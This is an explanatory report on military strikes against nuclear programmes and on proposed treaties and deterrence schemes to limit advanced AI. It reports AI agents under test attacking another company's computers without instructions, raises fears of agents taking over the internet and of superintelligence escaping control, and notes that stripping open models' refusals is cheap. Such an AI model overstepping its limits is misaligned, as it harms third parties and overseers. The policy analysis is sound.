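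An AI model could correct the kind of factual mistake that led Aum Shinrikyo to grow a harmless strain of anthrax, and could give a secretive group the outside opinion it was afraid to ask for. It would help less with manual technique or with a leader who does not want to hear bad news. Such groups have therefore probably gained more in knowledge than in practical ability. A group that downloads an open model can also ask questions without any company seeing them, but it still has to obtain equipment and materials.

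## Sabotage and military strikes on weapons programmes

Sabotage and bombing can destroy machines, buildings and stocks of material that a government already has, which sanctions and searches at sea cannot do. They do not require the target's consent or a supplier's help. But the government, most of its engineers and its reasons for wanting a weapon usually survive an attack. Attacks therefore mostly delay a weapons programme, and they can make the government want the weapon more.

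### When the law allows force

Under the UN Charter, a state may use force against another if the Security Council authorises it, or in self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Many lawyers also accept a pre-emptive attack against an assault that is about to begin. The traditional test, from an 1837 dispute between Britain and the United States over a steamship, requires a need so urgent that it leaves no choice of means and no time to deliberate. A preventive attack is aimed at a danger that may be years away, such as a reactor that has not yet started up. Most international lawyers consider preventive attacks illegal. Governments that favour them reply that once a bomb is nearly finished, it may be too late to find or destroy it.

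In *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, Fuhrmann also points to a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions that prohibits attacks on nuclear plants. It protects only power stations, with exceptions, and does not mention research reactors or enrichment plants. The United States, Israel and Iran have not ratified it.

### Osirak

In the late 1970s France was building Osirak, a research reactor near Baghdad, for Iraq. On 7 June 1981 eight Israeli aircraft destroyed it in under two minutes, before it started operating. Ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian died. Israel's prime minister, Menachem Begin, said that Saddam Hussein would otherwise have built several bombs and used them on Israel. The Security Council unanimously condemned the attack.

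The Osiraq reactor may not have brought Iraq close to a bomb. Reiter, in *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq*, collects estimates of how much plutonium it could have made in a year: about 1 kilogram according to the CIA, 2 according to the Iraqis, 4 according to the French and 8 according to the Israelis. By the IAEA's measure of 8 kilograms for a bomb, Iraq would have needed between one and eight years of undetected production for each weapon. Reiter thinks someone would have noticed, because diverting enough plutonium for one bomb would have taken about 1,200 movements of radioactive rods in and out of the reactor pool, and French technicians were always on site. France could also have stopped supplying fuel.

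Using new Iraqi sources, Braut-Hegghammer found in *Revisiting Osirak* that the attack led Iraq to start a secret nuclear weapons programme. Iraq's earlier pursuit of a bomb had been "directionless and disorganized", according to her study, as quoted by USC Dornsife. In *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, a 2011 Belfer Center policy brief, she wrote that Iraq wanted the reactor mainly to gain know-how, in case it later acquired one better suited to making plutonium and free of inspectors.

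After the attack, Saddam freed his leading nuclear physicist, Jafar Dhia Jafar, from prison and told him to build a weapon in secret. Jafar persuaded him to keep Iraq in the NPT, so that inspectors could confirm that Osirak was in ruins while the weapons work went on elsewhere. Without the reactor, Iraq turned to enriching uranium, which was slower and more difficult.

The programme grew, but nobody knows exactly by how much. Reiter reports an increase from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion. Khidhir Hamza, a former Iraqi nuclear scientist, gave the same figures in a 2003 television interview, but Reiter notes that Saddam's son-in-law called him a "professional liar". Hymans put Iraq's spending in the 1980s at about $1 billion.

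Others think the attack succeeded. Reiter cites Ehud Barak, a former Israeli prime minister, who estimated in 2002 that the attack had delayed Iraq by as much as 15 years. Kenneth Pollack, a former White House official, argued that the delay only had to last until the 1991 Gulf War, because inspections and sanctions then kept Iraq from building a bomb. The analyst Jeremy Tamsett emphasised that the attack forced Iraq to switch to uranium enrichment, which it never mastered. Reiter objects that Tamsett assumed the reactor could make 25 kilograms of plutonium a year, three times the Israeli estimate. He also thinks Iraq could not have had a working bomb by 1991 even without the attack, because its scientists had not solved the problems of explosives and design.

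The two sides agree that Iraq ended up on a slower technical route. They disagree about what Saddam would have done if Israel had left the reactor alone. The attack delayed Iraq's progress towards a bomb if he would have started a secret programme anyway, but otherwise it created the danger it was meant to prevent. Braut-Hegghammer's sources support the second view for the early 1980s, but they cannot establish what he would have decided later, during a long war with Iran. Chance also mattered a great deal. The former inspector David Albright estimated that Iraq would have had enriched uranium for two bombs by 1995 if Saddam had not provoked a war by invading Kuwait.

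### Inspections and invasion

When the Gulf War began in January 1991, the American target list included two Iraqi nuclear sites. Inspectors later found more than twenty. Fuhrmann notes that many bombs missed, and that some sites survived because the United States did not know they existed or where they were.

The Security Council then required Iraq to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons under inspection before it could freely sell oil again. Iraq obstructed the inspections. In June 1991 soldiers fired over the heads of inspectors who were photographing lorries loaded with enrichment equipment, and that September guards held a team in a car park for four days because the inspectors would not hand back documents on the weapons programme. The inspectors nevertheless demolished the main plants and removed the last bomb-usable uranium in 1994. By 1997 the IAEA could find no remaining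 capacity to make a useful amount of bomb material. In December 1998 the inspectors left, and the United States and Britain bombed Iraq for four days to weaken its weapons programmes. Fuhrmann finds that only one of the targets was connected to nuclear work.

Nobody inspected Iraq for the next four years, and American and British officials came to believe that it was rebuilding its programmes. Inspectors returned in November 2002 and had found no revived nuclear programme by the time the two countries invaded in March 2003. The two governments argued that older Security Council resolutions authorised the war, but most other governments disagreed. In 2004 the American-led Iraq Survey Group concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991. Well over 100,000 Iraqi civilians died in the violence that followed the invasion.

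Inspectors did far more to disarm Iraq than bombing did. But they had unusual powers, because Iraq had just lost a war and was under an oil embargo and the threat of further attack. Few governments would voluntarily accept inspectors with such powers.

### Stuxnet and the 2015 agreement

Stuxnet was a computer worm that the United States and Israel reportedly developed to damage Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz. It infected the controllers that set the centrifuges' speed, drove the machines too fast and then slowed them almost to a stop, while operators' screens displayed normal readings. Al Majalla's *Can Israel kill Iran's nuclear know-how?* puts the loss at roughly 1,000 centrifuges. Natanz had about 9,000 at the time. In 2012 the New York Times reported that Obama administration officials estimated the sabotage had delayed Iran's nuclear programme by 18 months to two years. Some experts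 doubted this, because Iran soon replaced the broken machines and its output of enriched uranium kept rising.

In July 2015 Iran reached an agreement with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China. Iran cut its installed centrifuges from about 19,000 to 6,000 and shipped most of its enriched uranium to Russia. For 15 years it would enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 per cent and keep a stockpile of no more than 300 kilograms. Inspectors could monitor uranium mines and centrifuge workshops as well as enrichment plants, and disputes over access to suspected secret sites had to end within 24 days. In return, Iran got relief from sanctions. If Iran broke the terms, any other party could bring back the UN sanctions through a procedure called snapback, which could not be vetoed.

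The United States left the agreement in May 2018, although the IAEA had repeatedly found Iran in compliance. President Trump objected that the main limits would expire and that the deal ignored Iran's missiles. A year later Iran began to exceed the limits. It stopped allowing the extra inspections in February 2021, and that April it started enriching uranium to 60 per cent, a level that needs little further enrichment for a bomb.

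A state that can build a nuclear bomb quickly may hope to deter its enemies without building one. *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability?* (2026) examines how this worked for Iran in the regional conflicts after 2023, and notes that the capability may also provoke a preventive attack.

### The strikes of June 2025

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations because it had not explained traces of uranium at undeclared sites. Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan the same day. Inspectors planned to visit it on 13 June, but Israel began bombing Iran that morning. On 22 June the United States joined the attack with 125 aircraft, including bombers that carried 30,000-pound bombs for underground targets, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *U.S., Israel Attack Iranian Nuclear Targets*. A ceasefire followed two days later. By then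 Israel had killed more than a dozen nuclear scientists. Iran put its total deaths at over 1,000.

After the strikes, nearly 22,000 Iranian centrifuges no longer worked, according to the Institute for Science and International Security, Albright's group in Washington (Iran International, *June strikes destroyed 22,000 Iranian centrifuges, think tank says*, 2025). But the attackers left some sites alone, including Pickaxe Mountain, an underground complex where Iran might do centrifuge work or store enriched uranium, according to the Institute's *Comprehensive Updated Assessment of Iranian Nuclear Sites*.

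Estimates of how long the strikes had delayed Iran's nuclear programme differed from the start. A leaked early American assessment put the delay at a few months, which the White House called "flat-out wrong", according to MPR News' *Early intel assessment says Iran's nuclear program was only set back* (2025). Israel's atomic energy commission claimed a delay of many years, and in July the Pentagon estimated one to two years. CSIS's *Disruption or Dismantlement* attributes the gap between the American and Israeli estimates to different doctrines, assumptions and tolerance of risk.

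The most important unknown is the uranium that Iran had already enriched to 60 per cent. A standard enrichment calculation suggests that about 170 of Iran's better centrifuges could turn part of it into enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb in roughly a month. If Iran can recover the uranium and has a small hidden workshop, the loss of 22,000 centrifuges delays its first bomb much less than it delays a large arsenal.

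In September 2025 Britain, France and Germany used the snapback mechanism to restore UN sanctions, which freeze Iranian assets abroad and ban arms sales to Iran. Iran responded by halting a deal it had just made in Cairo to readmit inspectors to undamaged sites, according to Castanet's *UN watchdog hasn't been able to verify Iran's stockpile*. It still allowed some visits by inspectors. Russia and China do not recognise the restored sanctions.

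### The 2026 war and the missing uranium

American and Iranian negotiators met in Geneva on 26 February 2026 without reaching a deal. Two days later the United States and Israel attacked Iran again. The strikes concentrated on sites for turning uranium into a weapon and did little new damage to enrichment plants, according to a study of satellite images by the Institute for Science and International Security, reported in the Jerusalem Post. American intelligence analysts judged in early May that the time Iran would need to build a bomb had not changed since the previous summer, as Slattery, Landay and Banco reported for Reuters.

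The fighting also endangered a reactor in a third country. The IAEA (2026) told its board in June that a drone strike on 17 May had damaged electrical equipment at the Barakah nuclear power station in the United Arab Emirates, and that the station had then needed backup power from diesel generators.

In mid-June the United States and Iran signed a 14-point memorandum on ending the war, and the IAEA's head, Rafael Grossi, expected inspections to go ahead, according to Reuters' *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections* (2026). Inspections did not resume at the bombed sites. On 9 September the IAEA's board voted 23 to three to report Iran to the Security Council, the first time it had done so in 20 years. Russia and China voted against, and either can veto new sanctions in the Security Council.

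By December 2026 inspectors could verify very little in Iran. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that in the previous quarter they had visited only the undamaged power station at Bushehr. Before the June 2025 strikes, the IAEA estimated that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent. This contains about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, more than ten times what the agency calls a significant quantity. The IAEA believes that more than 200 kilograms of the 60 per cent uranium remain at one site but has not been able to check, according to The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), citing a confidential document, reports that the agency also does not know exactly where the new Isfahan enrichment plant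 is or whether it contains nuclear material.

Iran's nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, said in late November that the IAEA could not demand inspections while it refused to condemn the attacks. He also said Iran had built underground sites because the United States and Israel threatened to bomb it, according to The Times of Israel's *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes* (2026). This explanation serves Iran's interests, and Iran also hid its first underground plants from inspectors. But the attacks gave it another reason for secrecy and ended what the IAEA calls its continuity of knowledge about the uranium.

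### Delay by agreement and by force

| Measure | Estimated effect | Whose estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Stuxnet, about 2010 | 18 months to two years of delay | Obama administration officials |
| 2015 agreement | Time to enrich uranium for one bomb rises from 2–3 months to at least 12 | Obama administration |
| June 2025 strikes | Time to build a bomb rises from 3–6 months to 9–12 | American intelligence, in JNS's *Iran still 9-12 months from acquiring nuclear weapon* (2026) |
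| 2026 war, to early May | No further change | American intelligence, in Slattery and colleagues |

By officials' figures, the agreement added nine or ten months to the time Iran would need to produce a weapon once it decided to, and the 2025 strikes added about six. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the agreement's covers only enrichment, while the strikes' covers making the whole bomb.

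How long a country stays further from a bomb also matters. Iran kept to the nuclear deal's limits from January 2016 until mid-2019, about three and a half years, and inspectors would probably have seen any dash for a bomb begin. In early 2023, after the United States had left the deal, a senior Pentagon official estimated that Iran could enrich enough uranium for one bomb in about 12 days. The longer estimate made after the strikes had held for almost a year by May 2026, so Iran had apparently not rebuilt much. But without inspectors, that estimate depends on spies and satellites, which had missed most of Iraq's sites in 1991.

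On this evidence, the agreement delayed Iran's programme at least as long as the bombing did, with far fewer deaths, and left outsiders better informed about it. Critics are right that the agreement only postponed the problem, but so did the strikes. Under the agreement, Iran kept its engineers and some of its centrifuges, and the main limits would have ended by 2031. The agreement's greater weakness was that it needed the consent of successive American presidents as well as Iran's.

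### The wider record

Sarah Kreps and Matthew Fuhrmann compared 16 attacks on nuclear facilities between 1942 and 2007. They found that the peacetime attacks modestly delayed the targets' programmes. Attacks during wars were less effective, because the attackers often missed their targets or did not know where the important sites were. The successful attacks came well before a bomb was imminent, when attacks are also hardest to justify in law.

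The sixteen cases are a small sample, and they are not independent of one another. In Fuhrmann's history, strikes on countries without finished nuclear weapons hit only four programmes, those of Germany, Iraq, Iran and Syria. Iraq bombed Iran's unfinished Bushehr power station several times. Attackers also choose targets they expect to destroy, so the results probably make force look more effective than it would be as a general policy. Each estimate of delay also depends on a judgement about what would have happened without the attack, which is still disputed in the case of Osirak.

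Governments have considered many more attacks than they have carried out. Egypt planned to bomb Israel's main nuclear site in 1967, and India came close to bombing Pakistan's enrichment plant in the 1980s. Fuhrmann and Kreps's *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* examined both actual and considered attacks from 1941 to 2000. It found that governments were more likely to attack when they feared what the other state would do with a bomb, and that the prospect of retaliation or condemnation deterred them less than scholars had assumed. Both still mattered in individual cases. Indian officials worried about condemnation, and Washington decided against bombing China in the 1960s and North Korea in 1994 partly because the military consequences would have been too severe.

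### Where force can work

An attack does the most damage when a programme depends on one place. During the Second World War, Germany's reactor research needed heavy water from a single plant in occupied Norway, and Allied saboteurs and bombers cut off the supply. Israel needed to destroy only one building in Iraq in 1981 and one in Syria in 2007. Fuhrmann listed six sites that an attacker would probably have to destroy in Iran. If each attempt has an independent 90 per cent chance of success, the chance of destroying all six sites is 53 per cent, and the chance of destroying twenty is 12 per cent.

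The attacker also has to know where the sites are, and an earlier attack makes them harder to find. Reiter reports that after the 1981 attack, Iraq asked Soviet intelligence officers how to disguise and disperse its factories. The attacker must be able to withstand retaliation as well. Syria did not retaliate for the 2007 attack, whereas North Korea could shell Seoul even before it had nuclear weapons.

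Finally, the target must be unable to replace what it loses. Iraq and Syria had relied on foreigners for their reactors, and neither found anyone to rebuild them. Iran, by contrast, makes its own centrifuges. Braut-Hegghammer therefore expects an attack to discourage some states whose programmes have barely begun, to have mixed results against those further along, and possibly to speed up the programme of a state that can already make bomb material. Force, like export controls, works best against a state that cannot build the missing parts for itself.

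Suppose a capable state has a 30 per cent chance of deciding to build a bomb and would need one year to do it. A strike lengthens that to three years but raises the chance that the state decides to build one to 60 per cent. The attacker is safer for three years and then faces twice the risk, unless it uses the time to reach a settlement.

Biological weapons programmes meet few of these conditions. A programme does not need a single large plant, and its buildings look like any vaccine factory or brewery. Iraq's main germ-weapons plant, Al Hakam, survived the 1991 war because the coalition did not know what it was, and inspectors demolished it in 1996. Before the 2003 invasion, American officials described mobile germ laboratories in detail, relying largely on an Iraqi defector who had made them up. Mistaken strikes can also damage civilian medicine production. In 1998, American missiles destroyed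 a pharmaceutical factory in Sudan that officials had linked to nerve gas on evidence that many experts later found weak.

Destroying a germ-weapons laboratory would set a state back very little, because its scientists would keep their knowledge and could start again with a frozen sample and ordinary equipment. Whether the attacker could withstand retaliation depends on the state rather than the technology, but a government with a hidden stock of a contagious agent could retaliate without missiles or aircraft. A raid might also release the agent by accident, because fire and explosives kill most microbes but do not reliably kill all of them. An accidental release occurred at Sverdlovsk without any bombing.

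## Proposals to restrict advanced AI by international agreement

No treaty in force limits how capable an AI system may be. Researchers have drafted several that would. The most detailed draft combines inspections, export controls and limits on research, and includes sabotage and military strikes as a last resort. It targets artificial superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at every cognitive task. The main fear behind it is that such a system would escape human control. Deliberate misuse is a secondary concern, although capping models' capabilities would also limit what a terrorist or a hostile government could do with them.

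### A draft treaty on superintelligence

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to stop the development of more capable general AI, possibly for decades. People could keep using existing systems. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit, published the draft in November 2025.

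The draft limits the number of operations used to train a model because nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it.

| Operations in a training run | Rule | Time needed on 16 H100 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10²² | No approval needed | Up to 7 days |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | American and Chinese inspectors must both approve, and only listed methods are allowed | 7 days to 2 years |
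| Over 10²⁴ | Banned, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine | Over 2 years |
| Over 10²³, to retrain a model that predates the treaty | Banned | Over 10 weeks |

The limit of 10²⁴ is strict. The largest training runs have used more than a hundred times as much compute, and 50 to 100 models had passed the limit by mid-2025. Scher and colleagues set it below the level they expected to be dangerous, to leave a margin for better training methods.

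Members would have 120 days to find every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, and bring it into a registered site. Owners would keep their chips and could run existing models on them. Inspectors would stay at the sites, measure power use and rerun samples of the declared work to confirm what the chips had done. They could also require slow connections between chips, which would hinder training but still allow finished models to run, because training needs much more traffic between chips. If inspectors could not tell what the chips were doing, the operator would have to switch them off. Other inspectors would track new chips from the factory to the data centre.

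The 120-day deadline looks too short. In an appendix to the draft, authorities are expected to register clusters of 10,000 chips on the first day and clusters of 1,000 by the tenth, but clusters of 16 only in the second year. Large data centres are easy to find from their heat and power lines, but Scher and colleagues are unsure whether clusters of 1,000 chips can be found, and they expect clusters of fewer than 100 to be difficult to find.

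The draft also restricts research that would make general AI more capable or much cheaper to train, research on spreading training across many sites, and the design of better AI chips. To check compliance, American and Chinese officials would interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in some organisations. Members would protect whistleblowers and offer them asylum. Scher and colleagues think this monitoring is feasible because the leading AI companies employ only about 5,000 researchers, of whom perhaps a few hundred are essential.

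That estimate may be out of date. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) attributes a sharp acceleration since about the summer of 2026 to AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI. Dario Amodei is the chief executive of Anthropic, one of the companies concerned. If AI does more of the research, a secret project needs fewer people, so fewer could report it. Scher and colleagues also warn that once models can substantially automate AI research, inspectors will have to monitor the use of finished models as well as training. In August 2025 they thought existing models were not obviously capable of this. Monitoring all use would be far more intrusive, and they accept that it might be impossible.

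### Vetoes, outsiders and admitted costs

An executive council, initially made up of only the United States and China, would run the agreement. Either could veto any decision, and together they could amend the treaty without the other members' consent. A member that suspected a secret site could request an inspection, and if the council approved it unanimously, the host would have to open the site within 24 hours. The United States or China could therefore block an inspection of its own territory, a weakness the Biological Weapons Convention shares. Scher and colleagues expect both countries to rely also on their own spies and satellites, and on inspectors in each other's data centres. Those inspectors could catch cheating at declared sites, but surprise inspections are most important for undeclared ones.

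Members would not sell AI chips or chipmaking equipment to countries outside the agreement. Outsiders would therefore have a reason to join, since members could keep using chips under supervision. If an outsider or a member tried to build superintelligence, the coalition would normally begin with sanctions and an appeal to the Security Council. Members could then sabotage the project, seize its chips or bomb its data centres. The draft justifies these actions as self-defence, but most international lawyers consider preventive attacks illegal, and a treaty cannot take away the rights of a state that has not signed it.

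A member could leave on 12 months' notice. During that year it would have to hand over or disable its large clusters and chipmaking equipment, and it could still face attack afterwards if it resumed forbidden work. These terms are much stricter than those of the NPT, which North Korea left with its reactor and plutonium intact. But a state that leaves to build superintelligence has little reason to surrender its chips first, so this requirement depends on the threat of force.

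Scher and colleagues concede that the agreement would mean giving up useful technology and the American lead in AI, impose costs on industry and financial markets, and risk exposing secrets to inspectors. It would also create powers that an authoritarian government could abuse. But they argue that the present course is worse, because one to ten people might end up controlling the first superintelligence. They also accept that no government is yet willing to sign.

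Their argument depends mainly on how large the danger is. They consider even a 10 per cent chance of human extinction unacceptable, and cite a 2023 survey in which 38 per cent of respondents from leading AI conferences put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10 per cent or more. These are opinions about a technology that does not exist yet. Someone who thinks the chance is 0.1 per cent could reasonably reject decades of restriction while accepting the rest of the argument.

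### How better methods wear away a limit

A limit on computing power weakens as researchers find cheaper ways to train. Scher and colleagues use an estimate from a 2024 study that the operations needed to reach a given capability fall to a third each year. If a capability takes 10²⁴ operations today, then after three years it takes:

10²⁴ ÷ 3³ ≈ 4 × 10²²

Sixteen H100s, the largest cluster that could stay unregistered, would need two years for the first run and 27 days for the second. After three years, the treaty would have to require registration of clusters with less computing power than a single H100 to give the same protection.

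The 2024 estimate predates the acceleration that Amodei describes, so the rate may now be higher. Nobody knows how much a ban on research would reduce it. The table compares the estimate with two assumed rates, one for research that AI speeds up greatly and one for a mostly effective ban.

| Years from now | Needs fall threefold a year | Needs fall tenfold a year | Needs fall by a factor of 1.3 a year |
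|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 731 days | 731 days | 731 days |
| 1 | 244 days | 73 days | 562 days |
| 2 | 81 days | 7 days | 433 days |
| 3 | 27 days | 18 hours | 333 days |

*Time for 16 H100s to reach a capability that now takes 10²⁴ operations.*

By the same arithmetic, a capability of the most powerful current models that takes 10²⁶ operations today would fit under the limit of 10²⁴ after about four years at the threefold rate, or two at the tenfold rate. Progress can also come in jumps. The 2024 study credits the transformer, the design behind most current language models, with a sevenfold saving alone, equal to about two years of ordinary progress. In an emergency, the technical body could lower the limits immediately for 30 days, but only if it noticed the improvement, and a secret project would not publish its improvements.

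The research ban is therefore essential to the draft, but it would also be the hardest part for inspectors to check. A better training method can be a few pages of mathematics, whereas a chip factory costs billions of dollars and occupies a known site. Past attempts to restrict ideas, such as American controls on encryption, delayed their spread by a few years at most.

### When the limits would end

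The draft agreement would stay in force until the danger had passed, but it does not specify exactly how to determine this. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, looked for a precedent in weapons and environmental treaties and found none that set specific conditions for ending the restrictions. Those treaties mainly set out how a dissatisfied member can withdraw.

Finke wants a condition for ending the treaty that measures the real danger, leaves states some freedom, is easy to verify and has worked before, roughly in that order of importance. No candidate does well on all four. A fixed date is easy to verify but unrelated to safety, and companies that expect the treaty to lapse can prepare to race as soon as it does. A period without serious AI accidents is easy to observe, but it would be weak evidence about more powerful systems, and anyone who wanted to keep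 the treaty in force could stage an accident. A council of experts might judge the danger better, but governments may not let it decide for them.

Technical tests have a different problem, which is that an AI system can pass one and fail soon afterward. In one example from Finke's paper, testers spent about 3,000 hours trying to make a system produce harmful answers, and nobody succeeded on all ten test questions. When the developer opened the test to the public, several people succeeded within five days. A treaty set to end on the first result would have ended too early.

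Finke therefore recommends postponing the choice. The limits would last five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing them. The conditions would have to cover AI beyond human control, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If members could not agree on them, they could extend the treaty for two years or end it. This gives governments time to learn, but an extension needs agreement, so a state that wanted the limits to lapse could withhold its agreement until the five years ended. Finke also assumes a limit on computing power alone. At the threefold rate, a run of 10²⁴ operations at the end of those five years would achieve what takes 2.4 × 10²⁶ operations today.

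Finke suggests four months' notice for withdrawal, while the draft by Scher and colleagues sets 12. Finke worries that an outsider will catch up while members are still bound by the agreement, and notes that the fastest construction of a leading data centre so far took about four months. Scher and colleagues worry instead that a member will leave and race ahead. If the coalition could keep chips from outsiders, as their draft requires, the longer period would be safer.

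### What a holdout could still do

China is the only likely holdout that can produce AI chips in significant numbers. If it stayed outside, the treaty would restrict China little more than existing export controls do. If it joined, almost no other holdout could build a large cluster without buying chips from a member or a smuggler. North Korea has its own uranium and centrifuges, but it cannot make the machines that print advanced circuits. A holdout could therefore rely on its own production much less in AI than in nuclear weapons, at least while AI methods need so many chips.

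Smuggled chips are a more serious problem. American officials say North Korea stole more than $2 billion in cryptocurrency in 2025, which would have bought about 64,000 H100s at that year's prices if it had found sellers. Chips already in circulation could also escape registration. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers have brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China. If 1 per cent of these stayed hidden and ended up in one place, they could finish a training run of 10²⁶ operations in about six months, at the speed Scher and colleagues assume.

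A hidden site of that size would use several megawatts and employ many technicians, so intelligence agencies would have a fair chance of finding it. A thousand chips use only about 0.7 megawatts, not counting cooling, and could fit in an ordinary factory building. They would exceed the limit of 10²⁴ operations in 12 days but would need more than three years to complete a run of 10²⁶. Small hidden clusters would therefore pose little danger at first, but the danger would grow as methods improve. An authoritarian government that stops technicians from leaving the country could hide such clusters for longer, because offers of asylum would do little to encourage those technicians to report them.

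A holdout could also avoid training a model by stealing the weights of a leading one or downloading an open one. Scher and colleagues accept that a treaty cannot recall published weights, so they limit only how much anyone may retrain them. But 16 unregistered H100s could pass that limit in ten weeks, and removing a model's refusals usually takes far less computing than the limit allows. A terrorist group seeking advice on a pathogen could therefore still use the models that are already public. The treaty would stop better ones from appearing, which matters more if today's open models still give poor guidance on making a weapon.

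### Threatening to sabotage a rival's project

In 2025 Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, proposed a form of deterrence that needs no treaty. They called it mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. If one state tried to gain dominance through superintelligence, its rivals would sabotage the project. They might first spy on it, then corrupt its training runs with covert cyberattacks, and finally attack power stations or bomb data centres. Since every state would expect this, none would try. The three argued that this already roughly described relations between the great powers. They wanted governments to make it more stable by stating what would provoke an attack and by building data centres away from cities.

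Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) requires a state to strike first, based on what its spies report about a rival's software, whereas nuclear deterrence threatens punishment for an attack that everyone can see. Satellites can detect a large data centre but cannot show whether its chips are serving customers or training a dangerous model. For example, if a rival had a 20 per cent chance each month of noticing that a project had entered its decisive phase, it would have a 74 per cent chance of noticing in time if the phase lasted six months. If AI sped up the research and the phase lasted two months, the chance would be 36 per cent. States are also likely to make the opposite mistake and attack over a threat that does not exist, as happened in the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

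Sabotage might also achieve little. Bombs can destroy scarce chips, but engineers can keep copies of model weights and code elsewhere, much as Iran kept its expertise after losing 22,000 centrifuges. Threats to bomb the most important targets, American and Chinese data centres, are also hard to believe because both countries have nuclear weapons. The United States decided against bombing China's nuclear sites in the 1960s, when China had far fewer means of retaliating.

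Supporters of MAIM can answer that sabotage does not have to begin with bombs. Stuxnet damaged Iranian centrifuges without starting a war, and a government that expects its training runs to fail mysteriously may see less point in racing. The most useful part of the idea is that fear of sabotage could also give both sides a reason to accept inspectors, who could show that a project was harmless. But if MAIM replaced an agreement, each side would have to guess what the other was doing and act on that guess within weeks. MAIM also would not stop a small group from misusing a downloaded model.

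### How far the nuclear comparison holds

Both the draft treaty and MAIM borrow from nuclear policy. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz 2025) reviews 43 works that do the same. These works describe both technologies as having peaceful and military uses, giving states a strategic advantage and being able to cause a global catastrophe. They also point out large differences. AI is software that people can copy, private companies lead its development, it changes faster than institutions can respond, and no event like the bombing of Hiroshima has persuaded governments that the danger is real.

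Hatz argues that the comparison is useful despite these differences. It supplies concepts, such as deterrence, for describing rivalry, and examples of mistakes to avoid. It also makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss, because governments once seriously considered the Baruch Plan. Boudreaux, whom Hatz cites, concludes from that plan's failure that rivals will not accept an AI plan that locks in one country's lead.

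The review is better evidence of how scholars use the nuclear comparison than of whether their advice would work. It covers only works that drew on a nuclear case and made recommendations for AI, so it leaves out people who found the comparison useless and wrote about something else. Hatz also counts it as a useful lesson when a nuclear policy turns out not to suit AI, a standard by which almost any comparison would be useful.

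Some parts of nuclear control would work better than others if applied to chips instead of uranium. Controls on supply carry over fairly well, because only a few companies make the chips and the equipment needed to produce them. Several of the works Hatz reviewed therefore recommend governing hardware rather than software, and Baker argues that this could make AI agreements about as easy to verify as nuclear ones. Accounting carries over less well. Inspectors can detect traces of enriched uranium on a wall, but chips emit no radiation. Eight kilograms of plutonium is also as dangerous now as it was in 1970, whereas the number of chips needed for a given capability falls every year. A thief can also duplicate a model by copying its weights, which is impossible with a bomb.

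AI is also a poor candidate for inspections under Vaynman and Volpe's account of when states accept them. Armies, companies and intelligence agencies all use AI, and the same chips can serve any of them, so close inspection would expose many unrelated secrets. The draft treaty allows less intrusive checks at sensitive military sites, which protects those secrets but makes the sites an obvious place to cheat. The best hope of solving this problem is equipment that confirms what a chip is doing without revealing anything else. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that secure versions would take two to five years to develop, and in late 2025 they knew of no significant progress.

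### Slowing down, stopping or staying ahead

In late 2025, tens of thousands of people, including many researchers, signed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. Enforcing such a ban would require something like the draft treaty.

Amodei wants to slow AI development without halting it. His September 2026 essay came after AI agents that OpenAI was testing that summer attacked the computers of another company, Hugging Face, without instructions to do so. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents could take over much of the internet. Under his plan, AI companies would first give outside evaluators nearly the same access as employees. Democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and limits on the pace of development. Finally, they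 would seek an agreement with authoritarian governments, to the extent that it could be verified.

According to Qubit's *Az Anthropic vezére szerint ideje globálisan lassítani az AI-fejlesztéseket* (2026), Amodei doubts that the last step is achievable and would slow down only as far as the American lead over China allows. The Indian Express's *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he also wants to keep advanced chips from China and stop Chinese companies from copying American models. Anthropic had just accused people linked to the Chinese company Alibaba of using 151 million exchanges with its model Claude to imitate the model.

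This condition severely limits the plan. Amodei hopes slowing down would gain an extra year or two, but Finke cites an estimate that American models are only about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. Without China's agreement, the United States could slow down for that long only if export controls and better security widened the gap.

In a second essay on 30 November, Amodei called pausing or halting progress "infeasible and undesirable" (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect the weights and improve the model's alignment, meaning how closely its behaviour matches its developers' intentions. The company will also wait 14 days after training a leading model before using it in research to make later models more capable. Amodei wants a law to extend that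 wait to 60 to 90 days for every leading developer, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). The law would also require risk assessments, outside audits and resident evaluators, and let the authorities stop the training or release of models that fail safety standards.

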